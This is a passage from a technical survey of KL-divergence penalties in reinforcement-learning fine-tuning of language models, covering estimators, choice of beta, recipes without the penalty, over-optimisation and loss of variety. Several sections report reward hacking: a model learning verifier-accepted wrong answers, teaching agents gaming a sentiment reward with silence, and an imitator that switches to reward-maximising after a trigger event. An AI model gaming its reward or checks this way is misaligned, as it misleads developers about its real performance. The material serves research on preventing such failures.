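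An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward. Language models almost never assign an exact zero, so in practice the penalty limits how much an answer's probability can grow. With rewards between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so an answer with a probability of one in a million can reach at most 2.2%. At β = 0.01 the factor has 44 digits, which is too large to be a limit in practice.

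### A pass/fail example

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference is right 20% of the time. The solution multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling, as Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, point out. The odds of success grow by the same factor, so the log-odds rise by 1/β. If p is the reference's success rate and μ the new one,

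$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Dymetman also gives a formula for the KL that the solution costs:

$$\kappa(\mu) = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{p} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}$$

For p = 20% these give:

| β | Added to the log-odds | Success rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

The cost levels off at −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats, the distance derived earlier for a model that gives only correct answers.

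No policy can reach the success rate μ at a KL below κ(μ), so developers can use κ(μ) to check whether a model has moved further from the reference than necessary. They estimate p by sampling from the reference before training, then compare κ(μ) with the reverse KL they measure over whole answers to the same prompt. If a model's success rate has risen from 20% to 65% at a KL of 5 nats, that KL is more than ten times the minimum required.

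The same β has very different effects on different prompts. At β = 0.5, a success rate of 1% under the reference model rises only to 7%, while a rate of 90% rises to 98.5%. To reach 90%, a model needs a β of about 0.23 if it starts at 10%, but 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target success rate instead, because a target of 90% means the same thing for a weak model and a strong one. The developer estimates the starting rate from a batch of reference answers, picks a target and computes β from the formula.

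All of this describes the best distribution, but a real network may be unable to represent it, or the optimiser may fail to find it. The next section covers what can happen in those cases.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

Computing the KL exactly would require summing over every answer a model might write, which is infeasible, so developers estimate it from the answers they have already sampled for training. Because KL adds up over tokens, they can apply the penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that developers usually give the reward once, at the end of the answer, and apply the penalty at every token.

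The two most common estimators are called K1 and K3. With $\rho_t$ for the reference's probability of the sampled token divided by the trained model's,

$$\mathrm{K1}_t = -\ln \rho_t, \qquad \mathrm{K3}_t = \rho_t - 1 - \ln \rho_t$$

K1 is the log-ratio. Its average is the reverse KL, but it is negative on any token to which the reference assigns a higher probability than the trained model does. K3 adds $\rho_t - 1$ to K1. This term averages to zero over the trained model's samples, so adding it leaves the mean unchanged, and it makes every value zero or positive.

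In the earlier example where refusals fell from 99% to 50%, K1 is −0.68 for a refusal and 3.91 for a compliant answer, while K3 is 0.30 and 2.93. Both average 1.61 nats. Many developers prefer K3 because its values lie closer together, so it gives a steadier estimate from a small sample.

Computing the KL over the whole vocabulary avoids sampling noise at each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used this method to train one model to match more than ten specialist models. It reports that estimates from the sampled token alone gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable. Storing a probability for each of more than 100,000 tokens at every position took too much memory, so the team stored the outputs of the specialists' last hidden layer and recomputed the probabilities as needed.

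### In the reward or in the loss

A penalty influences training only through its gradient, and an estimator whose average is right can still have the wrong gradient. For any estimator $\hat K$, the true gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\hat K(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \hat K(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat K(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

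The first part of the gradient comes from the estimator's value changing with the weights while the sampled answer stays fixed. The second comes from the samples changing, since answers with a high estimator value should become rarer. Adding the estimator to the loss gives only the first part, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step. Subtracting it from the reward gives only the second.

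In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out how this affects K1 and K3 in each position. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, using fresh samples and β values from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator | Position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | That of the reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable at several settings |
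| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 | Loss | That of a forward KL at each token | Stable, with lower scores than K1 in the reward |

K1 in the loss adds noise but has no average effect. A model's probabilities always sum to one, so pushing up every token in proportion to its probability changes nothing. In the stable runs, the Qwen model did about as well as it did with no penalty. A developer could set β to 1 and wrongly assume from the code that the term was anchoring the model.

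Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to high bias and variance. A small calculation suggests how the bias contributes. Suppose the reference model refuses half the time and the trained model now refuses 1% of the time. K1 is −3.9 for a refusal and 0.68 for any other answer, so subtracting it from the reward favours refusals and makes them more common again. K3 is 45 for a refusal and 0.19 for any other answer, so subtracting it makes refusals even rarer, which raises their K3 value further.

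K3 in the loss is the version that GRPO made popular, and it anchors the model to something other than the stated objective. Its gradient pushes up tokens in proportion to how much the reference prefers them, which is the gradient of forward KL at each token. For an answer one token long, the best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c - r(y)}$$

where c is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards still keep their ratios. In the pass/fail example, though, β = 0.1 now gives a success rate of 92% instead of nearly 100%, because forward KL makes it expensive to abandon the wrong answers that the reference used to give.

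K1 in the reward raised Qwen's scores over K3 in the loss at β = 0.05, with average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should default to versions with the correct gradient. K1 in the reward did better on every task, but the two versions constrain a model by different amounts at the same β, so part of the gap may come from one penalty being stronger. Comparing them at equal drift would settle this. The tests outside mathematics were all science exams, which would not show whether one version better preserves the model's refusals or manners.

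Shah and colleagues note that adding the estimator to both the reward and the loss also recovers the right gradient with fresh samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses K2, an estimator equal to half the squared log-ratio. Its average does not equal the KL divergence, but using it in the loss gives the right reverse-KL gradient for each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes using K3 for the value a developer sees and K2 for the gradient.

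Even with a correct gradient for each token's own penalty, the tokens that follow also matter, because an ordinary early token can lead into text where the two models disagree. Bai and colleagues show that the full gradient penalises each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, so penalising only the current token generally omits part of the gradient. Including the whole remainder of a long answer makes the estimate noisy, so their method clips each token's penalty and counts only a limited window of later tokens. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, a limited window gave higher accuracy than the full remainder.

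### Correcting for stale samples

Large training runs rarely sample every answer from the current model. One group of machines generates answers while another updates the weights, and developers often take several updates from each batch. When the answers come from an older model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, none of the four versions in the table has an unbiased gradient.

The developers of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) address this by multiplying K3 by the ratio between the current and the older model's probability for the token:

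$$w_t\,(\rho_t - 1 - \ln\rho_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The ratio corrects for the sampling, and because it depends on the weights, it also supplies the missing half of the gradient. Differentiating the product gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,(w_t\,\mathrm{K3}_t) = w_t\,\mathrm{K1}_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

so the term in $\rho_t$ cancels and only the logarithm survives. The difference is large for tokens that the trained model has almost given up. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.001, $\rho_t$ is 500. Plain K3 in the loss then pulls the token back with a weight of 499, whereas the corrected version uses 6.2 times $w_t$. DeepSeek's developers report that the unbounded weights of plain K3 produce noisy updates, which build up over training and degrade the model's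 outputs.

The correction works token by token, so it still ignores how each token affects later ones. An exact correction for a whole answer would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, but over thousands of tokens that product varies too much to be usable.

### Choosing beta

In this objective, β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. With a pass/fail reward and β = 0.1, ten nats of divergence lower the objective as much as a drop in success rate from 100% to zero. At β = 0.001, ten nats lower it as much as a drop of one percentage point.

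Recent projects span that whole range. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1, the robot-control model of *In-Context VLA* (2026) uses 0.01, and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) uses 0.001. By the pass/fail formula, a β of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the log-odds, so the best policy succeeds on practically every prompt that the reference can solve at all. At the optimum, a penalty that weak does almost nothing to limit success and mainly determines which of the policies that always succeed is best.

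The strength of a KL penalty depends on the scale of the reward as well as on β, so two projects that both report β = 0.01 may be anchoring their models with quite different force. GRPO usually divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which for a pass/fail reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. This has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation, so the real coefficient is half the stated one on a prompt the model solves half the time, and a tenth of it on a prompt the model solves once in a hundred attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing.

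In sweeps over β, small values have mostly worked best on the trained task. *In-Context VLA* reports fairly flat accuracy between 0.005 and 0.02 and worse results on either side. Smaller values let the policy drift too far from its starting checkpoint, and larger ones kept it from learning when to call its tools. Shah and colleagues tried no values below 0.05 in their runs with fresh samples, where scores fell as β rose, including on the science exams.

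Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, also found that a lower β gave better and steadier results when they trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics. However, their reference was a sharpened version of the base model, with extra probability on its most likely answers. Training towards this reference alone was unstable, so the result is weaker evidence about training with an ordinary reference.

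These sweeps mostly measure performance on the new task, where an anchor is bound to look like a drawback. A developer who wants β to preserve existing behavior also has to plot retention, as on the learning-forgetting frontier.

Developers can also set a target distance from the reference model and adjust β during training to maintain it, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A fixed schedule is simpler. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests one in which β shrinks to a half, a third and so on of its initial value in successive rounds. This schedule clearly beat a constant β, but not periodically updating the reference model, which a later section covers.

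### Whether to use the penalty at all

DeepSeek-R1, which prompted much of the work on training models to reason at length, was trained using GRPO with a KL penalty. Many later recipes removed the penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists two of them, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which rely on clipping to limit each update. Dymetman adds a third, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

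One reason for dropping the KL penalty is that a program that checks a mathematical answer has fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model. The next section discusses the errors that remain. Another reason is that the penalty accumulates over long responses. A drift of 0.01 nats per token is slight, but over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning it adds up to 100 nats, and at β = 0.01 the resulting penalty equals the entire pass/fail reward. The penalty also requires a second full-size model to score every sampled token.

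Reports from 2026 show large open projects mostly training without it:

| Recipe | Penalty towards a fixed reference |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Kept |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) | Dropped |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Strength varies by domain, and can be weak or zero for mathematics |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | Dropped for reasoning, with a repair stage at the end |
| Leum-VL (March 2026) | Dropped |
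| Mellum2 (May 2026) | Dropped |

*GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large model for coding and agent work, reports removing the KL penalty to speed up improvement. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that recent large open systems have converged on omitting it. This fits the newest reports in the table, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is a clear exception. Its report found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and it gives mathematics as an example of a domain where little or no penalty can work better. Most published experiments are also in mathematics, so the trend may be less informative about training for conversation or safety.

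Researchers who keep the penalty often do so for stability. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle using answers from models several updates old. With β at only 0.005, training stayed steady with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, while runs without a penalty became unstable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a sequence, and errors rose as training went on.

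Stabilising training and preserving the reference model's behaviour are different goals, and an anchor designed for one may not serve the other. *Target Policy Optimization* trains small networks from scratch with a penalty on distance from the model that produced the latest samples, so there is no earlier model to preserve. Bai and colleagues also penalise distance from a recent copy of the model, which they replace at intervals. Their method beat GRPO in all seven comparisons with stale samples, by up to 2.6 percentage points, and roughly tied with it on fresh ones. They say that it lets the model move away from its starting point over time. These results support some kind of KL term when samples are stale, but they give no reason to expect the model to keep its old abilities. Freshness seems to matter a good deal, since Mittal and colleagues trained on fresh samples for up to 1,000 steps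 with no penalty and saw no instability.

Training without a KL penalty does not necessarily move a model far from its starting point, which fits the earlier evidence that on-policy training drifts slowly. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) records a KL below 0.3 after 150 steps without a penalty, on tasks that mostly involve perceiving images, and takes this as confirmation that there was no catastrophic drift. However, by Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.3 nats still allows a behaviour to become up to 39 percentage points more or less common on a prompt, and 150 steps is far fewer than the thousands that DeepSeek-V3.2 went through.

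GLM-5 went through several such stages in a row, for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. Its developers write that optimising for different objectives in sequence can wear away abilities learned earlier, and they added a final stage to recover them. They took the finished checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, drew prompts from the teachers' own training sets, and had the model write answers. In place of a reward, each token received

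$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

This is K1 with its sign reversed. The final stage therefore uses a KL penalty as the whole reward, with several reference models instead of one. GLM-5's developers dropped the anchor while the model was learning and applied it afterwards, on prompts chosen for the skills they wanted to recover.

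## Reward errors and loss of variety under a KL penalty

A KL penalty only partly limits the damage from mistakes in the reward, though developers often keep one for that purpose. A model can stay within its KL limit on every training prompt and still give worse answers to those prompts or repeat the same few answers.

### A limit on distance, not direction

A KL penalty depends only on the trained model and the reference model, so it contains no separate information about which answers are right. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study the consequences when the reward comes from a verifier, an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. Some accepted answers are wrong, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Moya et al. call these hacks.

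Suppose training starts at the reference model, whose answers the verifier accepts with probability $p_0$, and follows the exact gradient of the penalised objective. The objective cannot fall along the way and acceptance cannot exceed 1, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{1 - p_0}{\beta}$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the trained model's probability of producing a hack differs from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Hacks therefore stay rare if the reference model seldom produced them and the KL is small. If 30% of the reference model's answers were hacks, a small KL keeps the rate near 30%.

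The bound helps only when the KL is very small. At 0.02 nats, the bound is ten percentage points, and a model that starts with 20% of its answers accepted cannot get above about 28%.

Under the formula for the optimal policy, correct answers and hacks keep their original proportions relative to each other because they earn the same reward. If the reference gives 15% correct answers, 5% hacks and 80% rejected answers, the optimum approaches 75% correct answers and 25% hacks as the penalty weakens. Hacks are then five times as common as in the reference, at a KL of only 1.61 nats. The ratio of correct answers to hacks stays at three to one for any β.

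Real training can do worse than this optimum, because all answers share the same weights and an update that favours accepted answers in general may favour hacks most. Moya and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace six digits using a table of rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits of the twelve-digit result. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, which the model could copy. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These runs had no KL penalty, so they show how far training can shift a model towards hacks without one, but not how much a penalty would reduce that shift.

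Moya and colleagues also prove that no method relying only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Two tasks can have the same verifier, prompts, answers and rewards, but in one the accepted answers of type A are right and those of type B are wrong, while in the other the reverse is true. Any method relying only on the record makes the same updates in both tasks, so an update that removes hacks in one removes correct answers in the other. This result applies to a KL penalty with a fixed reference. The penalty may still work on a particular task, but only because the reference happens to favour the right answers there.

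One fix is to audit some accepted answers for correctness. The method uses the audits to estimate which change in the weights would make hacks more likely, removes the part of that change that would alter overall acceptance, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2%. Auditing a quarter of them brought it to 95.2% and cut the number of labels per run from about 293 to 72. A version without the removal step did equally well by the end but took longer. The method needs reliable labels, which a digit puzzle provides automatically but most tasks do not. Its guarantee also doesn't cover any kind of accepted answer that has no chance of being audited.

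### Over-optimising a learned reward

A learned reward model makes errors of degree, and more training against it can turn small errors into large ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model, then levelled off and fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve as

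$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The same paper found that this curve also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

A KL limit helps here if the developer sets it near the peak, but outside an experiment there is no gold score to show where the peak is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule based on the amount of preference data. They find that the true gain grows roughly as

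$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K passes the logarithm of M, up to a constant, more drift gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats. The law fitted well for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. However, the experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a model by reinforcement learning, so the right budget for a real run could differ.

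### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether controlling the KL divergence is enough to get good results from a faulty reward. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of the model's output and X is the error. Whether KL control is enough depends on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as with financial returns. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

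If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy reaches any average reward the developer likes at a KL as close to zero as the developer likes. To build one, pick a high level t and shift probability until a share c/t of all answers scores above t. Those answers alone add at least c to the average reward. If $\bar F(t)$ is the share of the reference's answers that score above t, the KL is at most about

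$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises. The table compares a heavy tail, $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, with a light one, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, for c = 10.

| Level t | Share of answers above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

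In the bottom row, the average reward has risen by at least 10, yet all but one in 100,000 answers still come from nearly the original distribution. If true value is light-tailed, its average has hardly changed, so almost all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that training achieves nothing of value, though the rare extreme answers could also do harm. The formula for the optimal policy does not apply here because its normalising constant Z is infinite.

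These policies exist, but training won't necessarily produce them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to grow together, so true value could grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget, because making a few answers more extreme may then raise the reward using less KL than making most answers better. They argue for this with a toy model but do not prove it.

If the true value V and the reward error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit.

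Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, but its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If 1% of answers used the best sequence they found, the KL divergence would rise by more than 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03, which is very unlike the heavy-tailed case. However, no search can cover all possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

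The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality is less secure than the assumption that they are light-tailed. If a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, its errors can be light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the answers with the highest scores will be mediocre. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models look light-tailed.

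Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by bounding the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average can rise by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a tiny KL allows only a small gain. Pass/fail rewards already have this property. But bounding loses information when extreme outcomes matter. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a moderate one. Bounding also doesn't prevent hacks, which earn the same reward as correct answers.

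### Closeness to an imitation

A pretrained model imitates the people who wrote its training text, so a KL penalty that keeps a new model close to the pretrained one keeps it close to those people only indirectly. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can weaken the constraint.

A trusted person might never take some harmful action, while a model trained to imitate them takes it once in a thousand times. Pretraining minimises the KL averaged over the person's behaviour, which here is 0.001 nats, so the imitator looks nearly perfect. A new model that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the person. Even a model that takes the harmful action every time is only 6.9 nats from the imitator.

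The gap is widest in unfamiliar situations, where the training data contains little evidence of what the person would do. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator that averages the predictions of every possible computer program, giving shorter programs more weight. Each program that describes the person's behaviour has a counterpart that behaves identically until some event E and then switches to maximising the agent's reward. Until E happens, both programs predict the data equally well, so the counterpart's weight stays at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe E, the reward and the switch.

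A new model can therefore wait for E and then follow the switched program. The total KL is at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long the model runs afterwards. This bound is small if E and the reward are simple to describe. More training data helps very little because it only rules out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly.

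No real network is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in an experiment. An agent played a teacher in a text conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference model. The reward was how positive a separate model rated the student's replies. The researchers first tried an ordinary per-token KL penalty, but the agent either overrode it once it had found a good strategy or never learned anything. They then built a network that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

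With 20 nats of KL, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies, which were scored as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL came from the first few empty messages, because Mixtral itself predicts more of them once a conversation has gone silent. With 10 nats, the agents did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons, and to that of the 10-nat agents in 85%.

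With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would respond to a student with repeated silence even that often, so the agents were probably further from real people than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silences were at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower. Developers therefore need to monitor the KL over whole conversations as well as per token. The experiment did not test the claim that the policies with the highest reward are also simple to describe, which is the part of the theory that matters most for very capable systems.

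The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every reasonably plausible explanation of the trusted person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation gives action A probability 0.9 and B 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks a person for help with probability 0.3. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. Any model within a given KL of the imitator is then within the same KL of the trusted person.

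The drawback is that someone has to be available to answer requests, though these become rarer with time. The constraint may also keep the model from using strategies better than any human's. A more immediate obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where failure could be catastrophic.

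### How variety is lost

A model's answers can become narrower even when the reward has no errors. Reverse KL penalises a model only lightly for dropping answers, as the earlier refusal example showed. If a model drops a group of answers that made up a share m of the reference's output and keeps the rest in proportion, the reverse KL is only −ln(1 − m), while the forward KL is infinite. For m = 0.1, the reverse KL is 0.105 nats, which lowers the objective by about 0.001 when β = 0.01 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

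Reverse KL still favours variety to some extent, since answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies at the exact optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that no answer the reference could give disappears entirely, and treats this as protection against collapse. But an answer's probability can become negligible without reaching zero. If a length penalty lowers one correct answer's reward by 0.05, then at β = 0.01 that answer becomes about 150 times rarer relative to a shorter one.

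The disagreement over what causes the loss of variety is partly about whether training reaches the optimum. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss to reverse KL, which it says draws policies towards a single kind of solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which does not favour many good answers over one. When β is small, the two explanations are hard to distinguish because the penalty is too weak to undo a narrowing that began by chance.

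Experiments suggest that a stronger reverse-KL penalty can preserve variety, but with drawbacks that depend on the reference model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without a penalty. Adding one preserved some variety if the base model was already capable, but lowered training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six values of β on a half-billion-parameter model and compared them with replaying correct solutions found earlier in the same run. The figures below are for β = 0.3, the strongest penalty. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct.

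| Task | Method | Diversity score | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

The initial model already scored 0.91 for diversity on PantryPlan, so the penalty for moving away from it helped keep outputs varied. On MathIR, the same penalty left the model unable to solve most problems.

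Forward KL addresses the loss of variety more directly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* notes that minimising forward KL from the ideal policy is impractical because nobody can sample from that policy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) instead penalises forward KL from the reference, which developers can sample from. Its models kept several styles of solution, while those trained with reverse KL settled on one and did worse on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. But as with K3 in the training loss, the model also tends to keep the reference's wrong answers unless the developer filters them out of the samples.

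### ARMOR's test of weak and strong penalties

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied long training runs in which the reward keeps rising while accuracy on new problems falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a recipe without a KL term, until its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems peaked. They then restarted training from the peak checkpoint with several penalty strengths, using that checkpoint as the reference.

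Setting β to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the decline. With β at 1.0, the model stayed stable but stopped improving. Raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply, while the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed far higher. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was lowering the penalty by concentrating on a few of the reference's solution patterns and dropping the rest.

Their main runs test reverse KL imperfectly because they put the K3 estimator in the loss, which gives the gradient of a forward KL at each token. The researchers repeated the runs with K2, whose gradient is correct for fresh samples, and saw the same pattern. Both sets of runs took 16 updates from each batch, so many samples were stale and neither gradient was exact. The results show that the penalties developers use can fail this way, but they are weaker evidence about a penalty with an exact gradient.

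ARMOR removes the KL penalty and trains on some of the reference model's answers. The reference generates four answers to each prompt, and ARMOR adds one that passes the checker to the group of current-model answers that GRPO-style training compares. It also replaces the model's probabilities in the update rule with a mixture of about 90% current model and 10% reference, which allows larger steps on tokens to which the reference assigns high probability. When tested separately, the added answers stopped the decline but gave a lower peak, while the mixture raised the peak but did not stop the decline.

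| Model and starting recipe | Mathematics, before → after | Pass@16, before → after | Science questions (GPQA), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 → 45.8 | 60.5 → 62.3 | 38.3 → 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 → 44.8 | 56.8 → 56.8 | 40.8 → 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 → 54.3 | 70.6 → 72.2 | 49.9 → 56.3 |

Pass@16 held steady or rose slightly, so average accuracy improved without the model losing problems it could solve only occasionally. QAE, a variant that ignores most samples in each batch, had the weakest results. Huang and colleagues suspect that it often discarded the reference's answers, and longer training may also have caused some forgetting.

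Generating the extra answers increases the compute used for generation by about a quarter, and developers have to decide by hand when to update the reference. The method also skips any prompt that the reference fails to solve in four attempts, so it gives no practice on the hardest problems. If the checker is faulty, the method would train the model on any of the reference's hacks that the checker accepts, along with its correct solutions.

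## Mixing pretraining data back into fine-tuning

ARMOR limits drift partly by training on answers from the reference model, whereas replay usually mixes pretraining text into the fine-tuning data.

### The procedure and its loss

The developer picks a source of old text, sets the fraction p of training examples that will come from it, and interleaves old and new examples throughout training. For each example, the data loader draws from the old text with probability p and from the new data otherwise. Averaged over those draws, the loss is

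$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + p\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that mixing in a fraction p of pretraining data amounts to adding the old loss as a regulariser. Dividing the mixed loss by 1 − p gives the replay loss from the first section with γ = p/(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 1% and exactly 1 at p = 50%. Keeping the same number of passes over the new data takes 1/(1 − p) times as many steps, so 1% replay adds about 1% more steps and 50% replay doubles the number.

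Replay pulls the model towards the old data, which is different from pulling it towards the old model. If q is the distribution of the old text and H(q) its entropy, then

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

and the reference model appears nowhere. Suppose a sentence in the old text ends with a certain date 90% of the time, and the reference model gives that date a probability of 30%. A KL penalty on that sentence holds the probability near 30%, while replay pushes it towards 90%. Replay can therefore keep improving a model on old material and correct faults that a KL penalty would preserve. It can also change the model in unwanted ways if the replay text differs from what the model originally learned from.

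The two anchors coincide when the reference model wrote the replay text, because q is then the reference distribution. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that next-token training on such text has the same average gradient as a forward-KL penalty.

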